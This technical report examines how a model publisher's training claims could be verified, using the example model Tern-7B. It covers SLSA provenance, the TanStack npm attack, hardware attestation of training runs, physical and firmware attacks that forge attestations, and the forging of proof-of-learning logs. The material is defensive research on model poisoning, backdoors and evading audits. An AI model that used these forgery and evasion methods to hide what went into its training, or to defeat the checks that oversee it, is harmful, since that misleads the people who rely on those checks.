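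At Level 2, forging provenance takes an actual attack, although according to SLSA the attack may be easy. Level 2 is enough to deter an employee who could be fired for forgery. It also protects against dependency confusion, in which an outsider registers an impostor of a real package, because the outsider can't produce provenance from the real project's repository. SLSA doesn't directly address packages that merely have a similar name. At Level 3, forging provenance should take a vulnerability that most attackers can't exploit.

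Level 3 still requires the verifier to trust someone. On GitHub, a project currently reaches Level 3 by calling a shared build workflow instead of writing its own, so the verifier has to trust whoever controls the shared workflow.

No SLSA level covers organisations that deliberately produce malicious software, and the specification states that it has no solution to this problem when the software is closed source.

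### How far a training run resembles a build

In October 2023 Google proposed treating training as a build and the training data as a dependency, and argued that SLSA needed no special extensions for machine learning. But it added that existing SLSA platforms suited only models that can be trained without GPUs or TPUs, the specialised chips used to train practically every language model. Little seems to have changed since. The abstract of a talk at an OpenSSF (2026) conference in October 2026 states that AI models "remain outside established provenance frameworks such as SLSA".

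Training resembles a software build in that both take inputs, follow a script and produce files, and a platform could record the digest of each. But a typical software build takes minutes, while Tern-7B's training might take weeks on hundreds of processors. When machines fail, the job restarts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the half-trained weights, and engineers may change a setting or remove a bad batch of data first. Level 3 forbids one build from influencing another, yet a restarted job depends completely on a file that an earlier job wrote. The natural solution is to treat every restart as a new build and record the checkpoint's digest as one of its inputs. The finished model's provenance would then be a long chain of records, and a verifier would need all of them.

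Training data fits the scheme badly too. SLSA defines source as something that people directly wrote or reviewed, so a billion scraped documents that nobody has reviewed don't qualify. In SLSA's terms, D is a dependency, as Google proposed. But an artifact's SLSA level doesn't depend on the level of its dependencies, and the platform lists dependencies only on a best-effort basis. Tern-7B could therefore have Level 3 provenance that gives an incomplete account of its training data, even though the data probably affects the model's behaviour more than anything else in the build.

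An early version of SLSA had a fourth level that would have suited models better. It required a complete list of dependencies and "hermetic" builds, which use no undeclared inputs. Together these would come close to establishing claim 4, that the publisher trained on nothing else. The current specification omits this level but describes it as a possible future addition.

Who runs the platform matters even more. A small software project builds on machines run by GitHub, which has no particular reason to lie about the result, but a company that trains a large model usually does so on a cluster that it owns or administers. SLSA allows developers to supply their own machines and applies its requirements to whichever systems contribute to the provenance. A well-run training cluster could meet those requirements, which would hinder intruders, but the publisher would still be vouching for itself.

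### The TanStack attack

TanStack is a collection of open-source JavaScript libraries that web developers download from the npm registry. On May 11, 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes, two of each package, by the count in GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026). All of the malicious versions had cryptographically valid provenance.

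The attacker published the compromised packages without stealing the project's npm credentials. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the attack began a day earlier with a harmless-looking contribution to the project's code. A misconfigured automated job ran the contributed code with the project's own permissions, and the code planted tampered files in a cache of reusable files that several jobs shared. When the maintainers later merged unrelated changes, the official release job loaded the tampered files. The attacker's code then ran inside the real release process, where it took the short-lived token that identified the job and used it to sign and publish the packages.

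The provenance therefore listed the correct platform, repository and workflow, and its Sigstore signatures were genuine. A careful user who checked all of this would still have installed the malware.

On each victim's machine, the malware searched for credentials and tried to publish infected versions of any other packages the victim maintained. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* reports 404 malicious versions in the whole wave, across more than 170 npm packages and two on PyPI, the Python registry.

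One of the victims was Mistral AI, the publisher of Mistral-7B. Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) traces the problem to a developer's device and lists nine malicious npm versions and one on PyPI, each set available for roughly three hours. The npm versions didn't work because they depended on a file that didn't exist, but the PyPI version collected credentials from Linux machines. The packages were software for connecting to Mistral's models and contained no model weights. Mistral reports no impact on its wider infrastructure.

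The malware also reached two employees' devices at OpenAI and took a limited amount of credential material from code repositories that held the company's app-signing certificates. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports no sign that the certificates were misused, but the company replaced them and told Mac users to update. A publisher that keeps its model-signing key where its developers work could easily have it exposed in the same way.

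Outside researchers noticed the malicious TanStack packages within about 20 minutes, before TanStack's own staff did. According to InfoQ, TanStack acknowledged that the attack might have gone undetected for far longer if the malware hadn't accidentally broken the project's tests.

### SLSA's reply

Several reports said the malicious packages carried valid Level 3 attestations. SLSA responded that the attestations were valid but not Level 3. npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2. A Level 3 platform must prevent builds from planting false entries in each other's caches, reaching the platform's secrets, or carrying anything over into a later build's environment. The attack did all three, so SLSA concludes that a Level 3 platform would have blocked it.

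This defence of the standard is fair, because the requirements do rule out the shared cache. But if journalists and security firms could mistake Level 2 provenance for Level 3, ordinary users will too. A valid signature doesn't establish a level by itself, so somebody has to examine the platform, decide which level it meets, and configure the software that checks attestations with that level.

SLSA also acknowledges that isolation has limits. A Level 3 platform shows that it faithfully turned the source into a package, but not that the source or build instructions were well meant. Requiring the expected builder wouldn't have helped either, since these packages did come from it. A better clue was that both release jobs that published malware ended in failure, yet packages still appeared. Standard provenance checkers don't look for this, although a simple alert could have caught it.

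In June 2026, GitHub closed the route this attacker had used by stopping less trusted jobs from writing to the shared cache. In May, npm also added an optional step in which a person must approve each release with a second login factor before it goes out.

A short delay before installing new packages might have worked better than checking provenance. OpenAI had been rolling out settings that included a minimum age for new packages, and says the updated configuration would have prevented the download on the two affected devices. GitHub's Dependabot, which proposes updates to a project's dependencies, now waits three days before suggesting a routine one. Delays depend on somebody else inspecting the package in the meantime. Such inspection is realistic for JavaScript, but much less so for Tern-7B. A researcher can read malicious code in an afternoon, but Google pointed out in 2023 that inspecting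 a model isn't enough to tell whether somebody has inserted bad behaviour.

### When the source itself is bad

Three weeks after the TanStack attack, malware from the same family appeared in Red Hat packages. According to Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026), a malicious code editor extension gave an attacker control of a GitHub account. The attacker used it to push unauthorised changes to Red Hat's repositories, and 32 malicious packages reached npm. The packages were components of a web console, and Red Hat found no product that contained them. The changes bypassed code review, according to the security firm Wiz, quoted in Help Net Security's *Red Hat npm packages compromised in new Mini Shai-Hulud malware wave*.

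In this case the source itself was malicious, so even a perfectly isolated platform would have built the attacker's changes and signed an accurate record of the build. Red Hat's account doesn't mention build provenance, so this isn't a second example of malware with valid provenance.

SLSA has a separate set of levels for source code, which cover recording who made each change and whether it went through the required review. A user who demanded that evidence as well could have rejected changes that skipped review. For a model, this would protect the training scripts but do little for the dataset, which nobody reviews line by line.

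Independent rebuilding can reveal tampering during the build. Other parties build the same source on their own machines and publish the results. If the build is reproducible, meaning identical inputs always give identical output, anyone can compare the copies. A rebuilder wouldn't have shared TanStack's cache, so its clean packages would have differed from the malicious ones. But in the Red Hat case, a rebuilder working from the altered source would have reproduced the malware. SLSA adds that rebuilders must be truly independent, and that owners of closed code may refuse to share it.

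Nobody can rebuild Tern-7B this way because, as Zingg and colleagues point out, repeating a large training run gives different weights. But some of the steps before training can be repeated exactly. If the publisher made D by filtering a public web crawl, and the filtering code always gives the same output, anybody with the crawl could run the code and check whether they get the same Merkle root. A match would confirm where D came from, at a small fraction of the cost of training, but not that the publisher then trained on it.

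### What the record is worth for claims 2 and 3

Tern-7B's publisher can record claim 2 fairly completely by signing a statement that contains the digests of the training scripts, the configuration, the software environment and the finished weights. For claim 3, it can publish the root of D before training and refer to it in the same statement. An outsider can't alter any of this without invalidating a signature.

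If an intruder poisons D before the publisher computes the root, the publisher will commit to the poisoned version. Changing the stored data afterwards may also work, because the root protects the data only if somebody checks the data against it. The publisher can program the training job to verify each document as it loads and to stop if one doesn't match. The intruder would then have to take over the job itself, as the TanStack attacker did. An altered checkpoint would serve the same purpose as the tampered cache, and the publisher would sign the resulting model without knowing about the tampering.

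A dishonest publisher can commit to D and train on D plus benchmark B. SLSA also allows a build that leaves its input unchanged, so the publisher can train the model in private, upload the finished weights to a reputable Level 3 platform as an input, and run a job that copies them into a release folder. The platform then signs genuine provenance for the model, even though the training happened elsewhere. A careful reader could notice that the build took only, say, four minutes, but someone who only looked for a Level 3 attestation would miss this.

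Stricter isolation doesn't solve this, because Level 3 protects a platform from the people who run builds on it. When the publisher trains the model on its own cluster, it controls both the platform and the build, and users have to trust its account of what the cluster did. A user who doesn't trust the publisher needs evidence from something that the publisher can't control even on its own premises. SLSA's *Build Env Track Basics* takes a small step in that direction with draft levels for recording how a platform created and deployed the build environment, and on what hardware.

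## Attesting a training run with secure hardware

A publisher that trains Tern-7B on its own cluster can rewrite any record the cluster keeps, but it can't so easily use a signing key that Intel, AMD or NVIDIA has locked inside a chip. Trusted execution environments use such a key to sign a statement of what code ran. The statement can also tie dataset D to the finished weights, which a Merkle root alone can't do. How far the statement can be trusted depends heavily on who has physical access to the chip.

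### Remote attestation step by step

Asokan, in *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*, suggests thinking of an attestation from an Intel processor as a certificate showing that some data came from software with a certain hash. Intel's TDX protects a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on a real server. It produces the certificate as follows:

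1. The server starts the virtual machine, and a trusted Intel component hashes the software loaded into it. This hash is the measurement.
2. The program inside the virtual machine does its work. It can then give the processor a short piece of data of its own, such as a digest, to include in the statement.
3. The processor combines the measurement with that data and adds an authentication code that only it can compute.
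4. A small protected Intel program, the quoting enclave, checks the code and signs the statement. The signed statement is called a quote.
5. The verifier checks that Intel has certified the signing key and that the measurement matches an expected value.

Whoever requests the attestation can also supply a random number that must appear in the quote, so the publisher can't reuse an old one.

The verifier needs an expected value to compare with the measurement in the quote. If Tern-7B's publisher releases its training software, anyone can compute that value by hashing the software. If the software is confidential, the measurement is uninformative until an auditor who has read the code confirms that the measurement matches a program that trains the model as claimed. Someone has to read the code in either case, because a program that downloads benchmark B halfway through the run would still get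 a valid quote.

### Adding the data and the weights

*Laminator* (2024), from a group that includes Duddu, describes a training program that runs inside SGX, an older Intel system that protects a single program. It hashes the dataset, the network's architecture and the settings as inputs, trains the model, and then hashes the finished weights. The quote ties these four digests to the measurement of the program:

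quote = Sign( measurement, H(weights), H(architecture), H(dataset), H(settings) )

The extra hashing and signing added at most 0.32% to the training time, and 0.01% or less for the image and text models. These figures understate how much the method slows training, because the comparison run was also inside SGX and had no GPU. One text classifier with about two million parameters took 59 hours to train, and Tern-7B has roughly 3,500 times as many parameters.

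*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a TDX virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100 GPU. The quote includes a signed statement from the GPU about its firmware and settings, so a verifier would notice if the publisher attached an unprotected GPU.

A dataset too big for the protected memory stays on an ordinary disk, where the publisher could change it after the training program hashes it but before the program reads it for training. The program therefore fingerprints each record as it reads it. It converts each record to a number and multiplies the numbers together modulo a large prime. Since multiplication gives the same answer in any order, the fingerprint doesn't depend on the random order in which training draws the records.

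Training GPT-2, a small language model, took 401 minutes without these fingerprints. Fingerprinting every record as it was read added about 24 minutes, or 5.6% of the total. Loading the whole dataset into protected memory and hashing it once added about three seconds. The overhead for fine-tuning models of up to eight billion parameters was at most 2.3%, again compared with the same protected machine.

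This does much to support claim 4, that the publisher trained on nothing else. If the program fingerprints every record it reads, adding benchmark B changes the fingerprint. The publisher would still have to show that the fingerprint belongs to the dataset it committed to, because the commitment is a Merkle root, which is a different kind of digest. Chantasantitam and colleagues link two such digests with a separate attestation, which took 3.65 milliseconds per record in their tests. For a billion documents, that is about 42 days of processor time, though a publisher could divide the work among many processors and would need to do it only once. The verifier also needs to know the starting weights, since they could already have been trained on B.

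The same system could help the volunteer who makes a smaller, quantized copy of Tern-7B. The volunteer would do the conversion in a protected machine and publish a quote containing the digests of the original and the copy. Users could then confirm that a known program made the copy from the signed original, without repeating the conversion. Attesting the conversion of a model with eight billion parameters added 39 seconds to a job of about 13 minutes.

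### From one job to a pipeline

A quote for one training job doesn't cover the cleaning of the data beforehand or the fine-tuning afterwards. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) proposes a signed record for every step, each containing the hash of the records for its inputs, so a verifier can follow the chain back from the finished model. The records go into a modified version of Rekor, Sigstore's log.

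Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas by fine-tuning two fairly small language models, and report that it added less than 8% to training time. They call the results preliminary. Atlas lacked attestation for GPUs. It also hashed whole files, which left a gap between hashing and reading that Chantasantitam and colleagues later closed. All three Atlas researchers work at Intel Labs, and their design assumes that the hardware has no known vulnerabilities.

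AICert, from Mithril Security and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). This security chip, found on most server motherboards, records what software a machine started with. AICert uses a virtual TPM on Microsoft's Azure cloud, so its users presumably have to trust Microsoft as well. Millet's *AICert v1.0* describes the result as an unforgeable model card that ties the weights to hashes of the data and code.

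This is the vendor's own account, and it gives no overhead figure. The July 2024 version worked only for fine-tuning on publicly available data. Aguirre and Millet acknowledge that nobody outside the project had audited it and that its robustness was untested. They also write that a verifier could confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors, but later list detecting poisoned models and datasets as an unsolved problem. The second statement is more believable, because a dataset's hash doesn't reveal whether the data is poisoned.

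### GPUs, and then many GPUs

Before GPUs had their own protection, a publisher could attest the program on the main processor, but most of the arithmetic happened on the GPU, outside the protected area. GPU confidential computing extends the protection to the GPU and encrypts the data passing between it and the main processor. NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU on sale to offer this.

Large training jobs need many GPUs that constantly exchange results. In a common arrangement, each GPU has a copy of the model, works on different text, and shares its proposed corrections to the weights. With *n* GPUs, each GPU performs 4(*n* − 1) encryption and decryption operations per exchange. GPT-2-XL requires 142 exchanges in every training step, so with four GPUs, each GPU performs 4 × 3 × 142 = 1,704 of these operations per step.

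Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, estimated how much secure hardware would slow training. On four GPUs, a training step took 8.68 times as long on average across six models, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL. Sending fewer, larger batches reduced the slowdown for GPT-2-XL to 3.03 times. NVIDIA hadn't released the necessary drivers, so they imitated the encryption with their own software. The results show why the problem is hard, but they are a poor guide to the slowdown on newer chips with dedicated encryption hardware.

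Protection has since spread to larger groups of GPUs:

- **Hopper (H100 and H200).** The standard mode allows one GPU per protected virtual machine. Another mode covers eight GPUs and four switches, but leaves the links between the GPUs unencrypted.
- **Blackwell (B200).** The GPUs encrypt their links in hardware at close to full speed, according to a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, where a user also reports working systems with eight GPUs. NVIDIA now lists the B200 as supporting several GPUs in one protected machine.
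- **Vera Rubin.** NVIDIA announced this system in January 2026. VentureBeat describes it as the first to protect a full rack, with 72 GPUs and 36 main processors. By the middle of the year it was in production, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*.

Traffic between separate machines is harder to protect efficiently. Lee and colleagues note that it must pass through the main processors, whose encryption becomes the bottleneck. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) measures training on a single machine with eight B200s and excludes transfers between machines, which it calls structurally harder. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) studied Blackwell machines running finished models and also found a bottleneck in the protected data path rather than in the GPU.

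This may not be a serious obstacle for Tern-7B. Suppose its publisher trains it on two trillion tokens, the word fragments a language model reads. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, which gives 6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion, or about 8.4 × 10²² operations. If each GPU performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, eight GPUs would need about four months and a rack of 72 about two weeks, before any slowdown from the encryption. So it seems feasible to train a model of this size inside one protected rack, but not the largest open models. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, cite 16,384 H100s for Llama-3.1-405B, which would fill about 228 such racks.

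A run on many machines also produces many quotes, and a verifier has to establish that together they describe one honest run. Chantasantitam and colleagues think their fingerprints could be combined across machines, because each is a product of numbers, but leave the problem of corrupted machines to future work.

### What a start-up measurement misses

*VerifiableFL* (Guo, Vaswani and colleagues, 2024) argues that trusted execution environments are the wrong tool for claims about training. The paper studies federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together without sharing their data. A normal attestation measures the software once, when the protected machine starts. It shows that training began from a known state but gives little evidence of what happened in the following weeks. If one participant skips the step in round 40 that removes personal information, its start-up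 measurement stays the same.

The objection applies fully to a measurement alone, and only partly to Laminator and its successor, which sign digests of the inputs and outputs when the job ends. But a single quote at the end suits a job that runs without interruption, and Tern-7B's training job would probably be interrupted.

Guo and colleagues propose instead a signed record for each step, containing hashes of the step's inputs, code, and outputs. An auditor joins the records into a graph by matching the outputs of one step with the inputs of the next. Suppose Tern-7B's publisher took a checkpoint out of the protected machine, trained it on benchmark B overnight, and put it back. The next step would start from weights that no recorded step had produced, and the auditor would find a gap in the graph.

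The steps run in what Guo and colleagues call exclaves, protected environments that keep their code and data intact but hold no secrets. In many existing systems, the signing key is in memory that software can access, so anyone who reads that memory can forge statements. In Intel's SGX, for example, the key is in the quoting enclave. An exclave would leave signing to a separate security processor.

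Guo and colleagues compared their system with ordinary unprotected training, which is a fairer test than Laminator's. Their system reduced training speed by less than 10% for the larger models, while running each participant's software in a normal protected virtual machine reduced it by up to 6%. One tiny image model trained 29% slower because the fixed overhead was a larger share of its training time. The largest model tested had only 137 million parameters. The prototype also had to imitate part of the hardware, because AMD doesn't let outsiders load modified firmware onto its security processor.

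The records themselves would take little time to produce for Tern-7B. Guo and colleagues needed 0.69 seconds to hash a gigabyte and three milliseconds to sign the result. A full checkpoint might take up 100 gigabytes, including the extra numbers needed to resume training, so hashing it would take a little over a minute. The publisher could do that every few hours without much trouble.

### Researchers have forged attestations

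Since September 2025, several research teams have shown that an attacker can produce a valid quote without a genuine chip doing what it reports, which undermines the assumption behind everything so far. Most of the attacks use a small device fitted between a server's processor and its memory.

The WireTap and Battering RAM attacks, both from 2025, worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory, according to SecurityWeek. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* puts the cost of WireTap's hardware at under $1,000 and the time at under 45 minutes. The WireTap researchers extracted a signing key and used it to forge SGX quotes that Intel's own verification software accepted. They used a forged attestation to join a blockchain's test network, which then sent them one of its central secrets.

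TEE.fail followed in October 2025 and worked on servers with the newer DDR5 memory, including those that run TDX. CyberInsider reports that the equipment again cost under $1,000. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attacker needs physical access and must also compromise the server's operating system kernel. That would hinder a burglar but not the server's owner. The researchers state on their website, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), that some of the attestation keys came from fully updated machines in trusted status, so a verifier who required the latest security updates would not have detected the attack.

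The attack also undermined NVIDIA's attestation, which relies on the protected virtual machine on the main processor. With a stolen key, an attacker could run AI workloads without any of the protections and still pass the check. Tern-7B's publisher, for example, could train on D plus B using ordinary GPUs and then sign a quote that lists only D.

In *DDRop* (September 2026), De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues presented a smaller device for DDR5 servers that an attacker can install in minutes. They used it to forge attestation reports on Intel TDX. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* puts the cost at under $200. The attacker needs software control of the server and brief physical access. The attack had a more limited effect on AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP.

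In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack that needed no physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that anyone who controlled an AMD server's start-up firmware could forge SEV-SNP attestations every time. Guo and colleagues built their exclave prototype on SEV-SNP, so keeping secrets out of software wouldn't have been enough to protect it.

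The chip makers responded differently to the two kinds of attack. AMD issued firmware updates against Fabricked, but SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD planned to mitigate TEE.fail. Both companies also consider DDRop outside the threats their products are meant to resist, because it requires physical access. No simple software patch can fix DDRop because the weakness is in the hardware.

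### Who owns the machines

The makers' position is reasonable for their intended customers. A hospital that rents a cloud server wants to keep its data from the cloud company's administrators and from other customers, few of whom can physically open the server. The cloud company also has locks and guards, and a lot to lose if somebody finds a strange device in one of its servers.

Training claims reverse this arrangement. If Tern-7B's publisher owns the cluster, the party whose honesty is in doubt also has physical access to the hardware. It controls all the software and can open a server without being interrupted. The equipment for an attack costs a few hundred dollars, which is trivial compared with the cost of training a model. Chantasantitam and colleagues aim to stop a malicious publisher from generating false attestations, but they exclude physical attacks, and so does Atlas. Neither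 can therefore offer much assurance against a determined, dishonest publisher that trains on its own machines.

Attestation is still useful against an intruder who breaks in remotely. Swapping the training program changes the measurement, and a poisoned checkpoint has the wrong digest. An employee with access to the server room is harder to defend against.

The publisher could make its claims more credible by training at a site that belongs to someone else, such as a cloud company, because it would then need an accomplice to tamper with the hardware. The cloud company could still cheat, and Fabricked shows that it might not have to touch the server to do so. But it has little reason to lie about whether Tern-7B was trained on benchmark B. This safeguard is weaker when a cloud company publishes models that it trains in its own data centres.

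Moving the run elsewhere doesn't help if the verifier can't tell where it took place. Attestation shows which software is running, but not where the machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that attackers could silently redirect a connection meant for a genuine protected server to a compromised one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this.

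A publisher could also present a forged quote from a server in its own basement and claim it came from the cloud. To prevent this, the cloud company could publish a list of its machines' attestation identities, and verifiers could reject quotes from any others. WireTap's discoverers similarly advise blockchain networks to stop trusting arbitrary machines based on attestation alone. Users of Tern-7B would then have to trust the cloud company as well as the chip, but a dishonest publisher would have to corrupt someone else to fool them.

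### Dependence on a few chip makers

Even when a neutral party controls the machines, trusting a quote requires trusting the company that certifies the signing key. A typical protected training job needs a processor from Intel or AMD and a GPU from NVIDIA, so a mistake by either supplier can invalidate the result. Chantasantitam and colleagues also used an NVIDIA online service to check the GPU's attestation.

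Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that a handful of vendors control the chips, and that international verification can't rest on any single firm's supply chain. A company choosing a model may not be much bothered by this dependence, because it already trusts these vendors with its own data. It is a bigger problem for governments that want to verify each other's training runs. A certificate from a company under a rival's jurisdiction is unlikely to reassure a government that suspects that rival.

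Chips designed for verification might resist tampering better, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that it would take six to ten years to specify, manufacture, certify and install them. An open design would reduce dependence on particular vendors, though they expect that agreeing on one internationally would take even longer. They favour combining cryptographic proofs with devices that monitor a cluster's network, which they estimate would take about three years. This comparison makes their own proposal look better than it should, because the three years would produce only a deployable proof of concept, while the six to ten years include installation across whole clusters.

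## Checking a training run by repeating parts of it

Tern-7B's publisher could offer evidence that doesn't depend on Intel or NVIDIA by letting a verifier redo some of the training. Training is a long series of steps, each of which adjusts the current weights so that the model predicts a batch of text slightly better. Each step also updates the optimizer state, a set of running averages that influence later adjustments. Anyone who has the weights and optimizer state from before a step, the batch and the code can calculate what the weights and optimizer state should be afterwards and compare them with the publisher's record.

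Repeating every step would take as much compute as training the model did. Research on these replay checks is therefore mostly about how few steps a verifier can repeat and still catch a dishonest publisher.

### Proof-of-learning and its forgeries

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes settling disputes over who trained a model by checking a log of the training, which the real owner would have and a thief wouldn't. During training, the owner saves the weights every *k* steps and records which data went into each step. A verifier loads one saved checkpoint, trains for *k* steps on the listed data, and measures how far the result is from the next checkpoint. The two rarely match exactly, so the verifier accepts any difference within a threshold δ. To save work, the verifier repeats only the largest updates in each pass through the data, on the theory that a faked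 log would contain unusually big jumps.

Jia and colleagues argued that faking a log would take at least as much computation as training the model, because working backwards from the final weights is at least as hard as training forwards. Later that year, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, described how to forge a log without working backwards. The thief invents a series of checkpoints that lead from a starting point to the stolen weights, each less than δ from the last. The thief then alters some training data so that it produces almost no update. When the verifier repeats the training from one checkpoint, the weights hardly move, so they end up within δ of the next checkpoint.

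All seven inventors of proof-of-learning later helped write *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), which found that the earlier forgery worked only if the forger could choose *k*. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues had set *k* to 100 steps between checkpoints and allowed a 10% difference in the weights. But the verifier is supposed to choose *k*, and a smaller value defeats the attack. Fang and colleagues also devised new forgeries that worked across different settings and took a fraction as much computation. These exploited the tolerance for small differences and the rule of checking the largest updates, which lets a forger decide which updates the verifier will check. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody can prove a scheme of this kind secure without a better theory of how deep learning works.

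Proof-of-learning also wasn't designed for a case like Tern-7B's, because it is meant to stop people who want to spend less than an honest trainer would. A publisher that secretly trained on benchmark B has already paid for a full training run, and might be willing to pay more to hide what was in it.

### Proof of training data

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) considered how to check which data a developer used. The developer would hand over a training transcript containing the settings, the data in order, and the intermediate weights. One of Shavit's worries was that a dishonest developer might construct a false transcript that led to exactly the same final weights.

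Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tried to rule this out by deriving the random seed from the data itself:

s = H( H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₙ) ‖ r )

Here d₁ to dₙ are the documents and *r* is a number the publisher picks so it can run more than one experiment on the same data. The seed *s* determines the starting weights and the order of the documents. Changing any document changes the seed and therefore the whole order. If the publisher trains on D plus B, it can't easily find an innocent dataset afterwards that explains the same checkpoints, because that dataset would produce a different order.

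To check whether the checkpoints fit the stated order, Choi and colleagues rely on temporary overfitting. A model does unusually well on text it has just trained on, and this advantage fades as training continues. For a document *d* and weights *W*, they calculate:

M(d, W) = (average loss on text held out of training) − (loss on d)

Loss measures how badly the model predicts a text, so M is high when the model remembers *d*. M should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on *d*. In tests on GPT-2, with 124 million parameters and a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, the jump usually appeared there. Checking 1% of the data takes about 1.3% of the compute used for the original training, which is little enough to cover every checkpoint. The test exposed fake checkpoints made by averaging two others, and places where two different runs had been joined. It also helped flag segments where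 the publisher had skipped some of the data it claimed to use.

The memory test is much weaker at detecting added data, because the verifier can only measure memory of the declared documents, which looks the same whether or not the model also trained on others. When Choi and colleagues added 50% more text from the same source to a segment, the test showed no difference. Extra training also moves the weights further than expected, and they could see this for the 50% addition and for a 5% addition of code. But 5% of one of their segments is about 25 million tokens. If benchmark B has 1,000 questions of 100 tokens each, it would be about 0.02% of a segment. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect small additions, including those that insert a backdoor.

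Claim 4 is slightly easier to check than this suggests, because B is public. A verifier with all the checkpoints could measure M on B's questions and look for a sudden jump. This might catch a publisher that trained on B word for word, but a careful one would paraphrase the questions or wait for M to fall before saving the next checkpoint.

Any check that tolerates small differences has another problem with claim 4. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, concluded that using training logs to prove a model has forgotten some data isn't always well defined. A batch that includes a disputed document and a different batch without it can produce nearly the same update. *zkUnlearner* (2025) treats finding such a substitute as a game that a forger tries to win. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*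 (2024) found that the imitation was closest when the forger had to replace only one example in the batch, and quickly got worse as the number grew. A publisher that slipped in B's questions one at a time would therefore have the easiest kind of batch to forge. It would be much harder to find a substitute that gave *exactly* the same update, so the verifier would like to set δ to zero.

### Why repeated runs differ, and what it costs to stop them

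Large training runs don't normally repeat exactly, as Zingg and colleagues say, mostly because of choices that favour speed. Computers round nearly every result, so the order of additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.004, which it rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01.

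A GPU splits a long sum into many parts and may combine them in whatever order they finish. Software libraries also choose between several ways of doing the same operation, sometimes by timing them, and the number of GPUs affects how each sum is divided. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows that results vary more with lower-precision arithmetic. Moving a model from two GPUs to four changed 18 times as many of its predicted tokens with a 4-bit number format as with the usual 16-bit one.

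*OPEN-1B* distinguishes determinism, where the same machine always gives the same result, from reproducibility, where different kinds of hardware also agree bit for bit. The second costs far more:

| What gives identical results | Test | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat runs on the same hardware and layout | Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues: a Llama model with 7 billion parameters on eight H100s | 1.6–8.2% more time |
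| Different numbers of GPUs, and GPUs from both AMD and NVIDIA | Rhyner and colleagues: models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, in 4-bit arithmetic | 11.8–60.5% more time per step for larger inputs |
| NVIDIA GPUs, Apple GPUs and ordinary processors | *OPEN-1B*: 1.6 billion parameters on up to 48 H100s | 5.2–6.8 times as long |

The first row is the most relevant to Tern-7B because its model has the same number of parameters. Most of that overhead comes from the backward pass of attention. The figure applies when each GPU holds part of the model's weights and fetches the rest as needed. Developers of larger models often also split individual matrix calculations across GPUs. For that layout, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that the existing deterministic settings reduce communication bandwidth by 64–89%, and propose writing new software to avoid this.

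Determinism also helps developers, because it makes bugs much easier to track down. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training system for DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese model, as deterministic from end to end. A publisher that already trains this way could allow exact replay checks with little extra work.

The verifier would then need the same type of GPU in the same arrangement, which is easy to rent this year but may be hard to rent in ten years. OPEN-1B's training run should remain checkable for longer. Gensyn, which trained OPEN-1B, fixed the order of addition in every sum and made the order of the data independent of the number of machines. It published a hash for every step and a checkpoint every 100 steps. An auditor can replay the whole cluster's work for one step on a single device by doing each GPU's share in turn. The plan is for many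 volunteers to certify a few steps each.

The run has about 85,000 steps to certify. Judging by the speed Gensyn measured on eight H100s, one H100 would need about 15 minutes per step and well over two years for the whole run. The slow arithmetic also limited Gensyn to a tenth of the training text used for a comparable open model, and OPEN-1B does worse on benchmarks as a result.

### How many steps to repeat

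Suppose the publisher's record contains *k* false steps, and the verifier replays each step with probability *p*. Each false step escapes with probability 1 − p, so the probability of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 1%, the verifier catches a single false step 1% of the time. It catches a publisher with 69 false steps about half the time, and one with 300 about 95% of the time. The verifier only needs to find one false step, since any mismatch in an exact comparison shows that the record is wrong.

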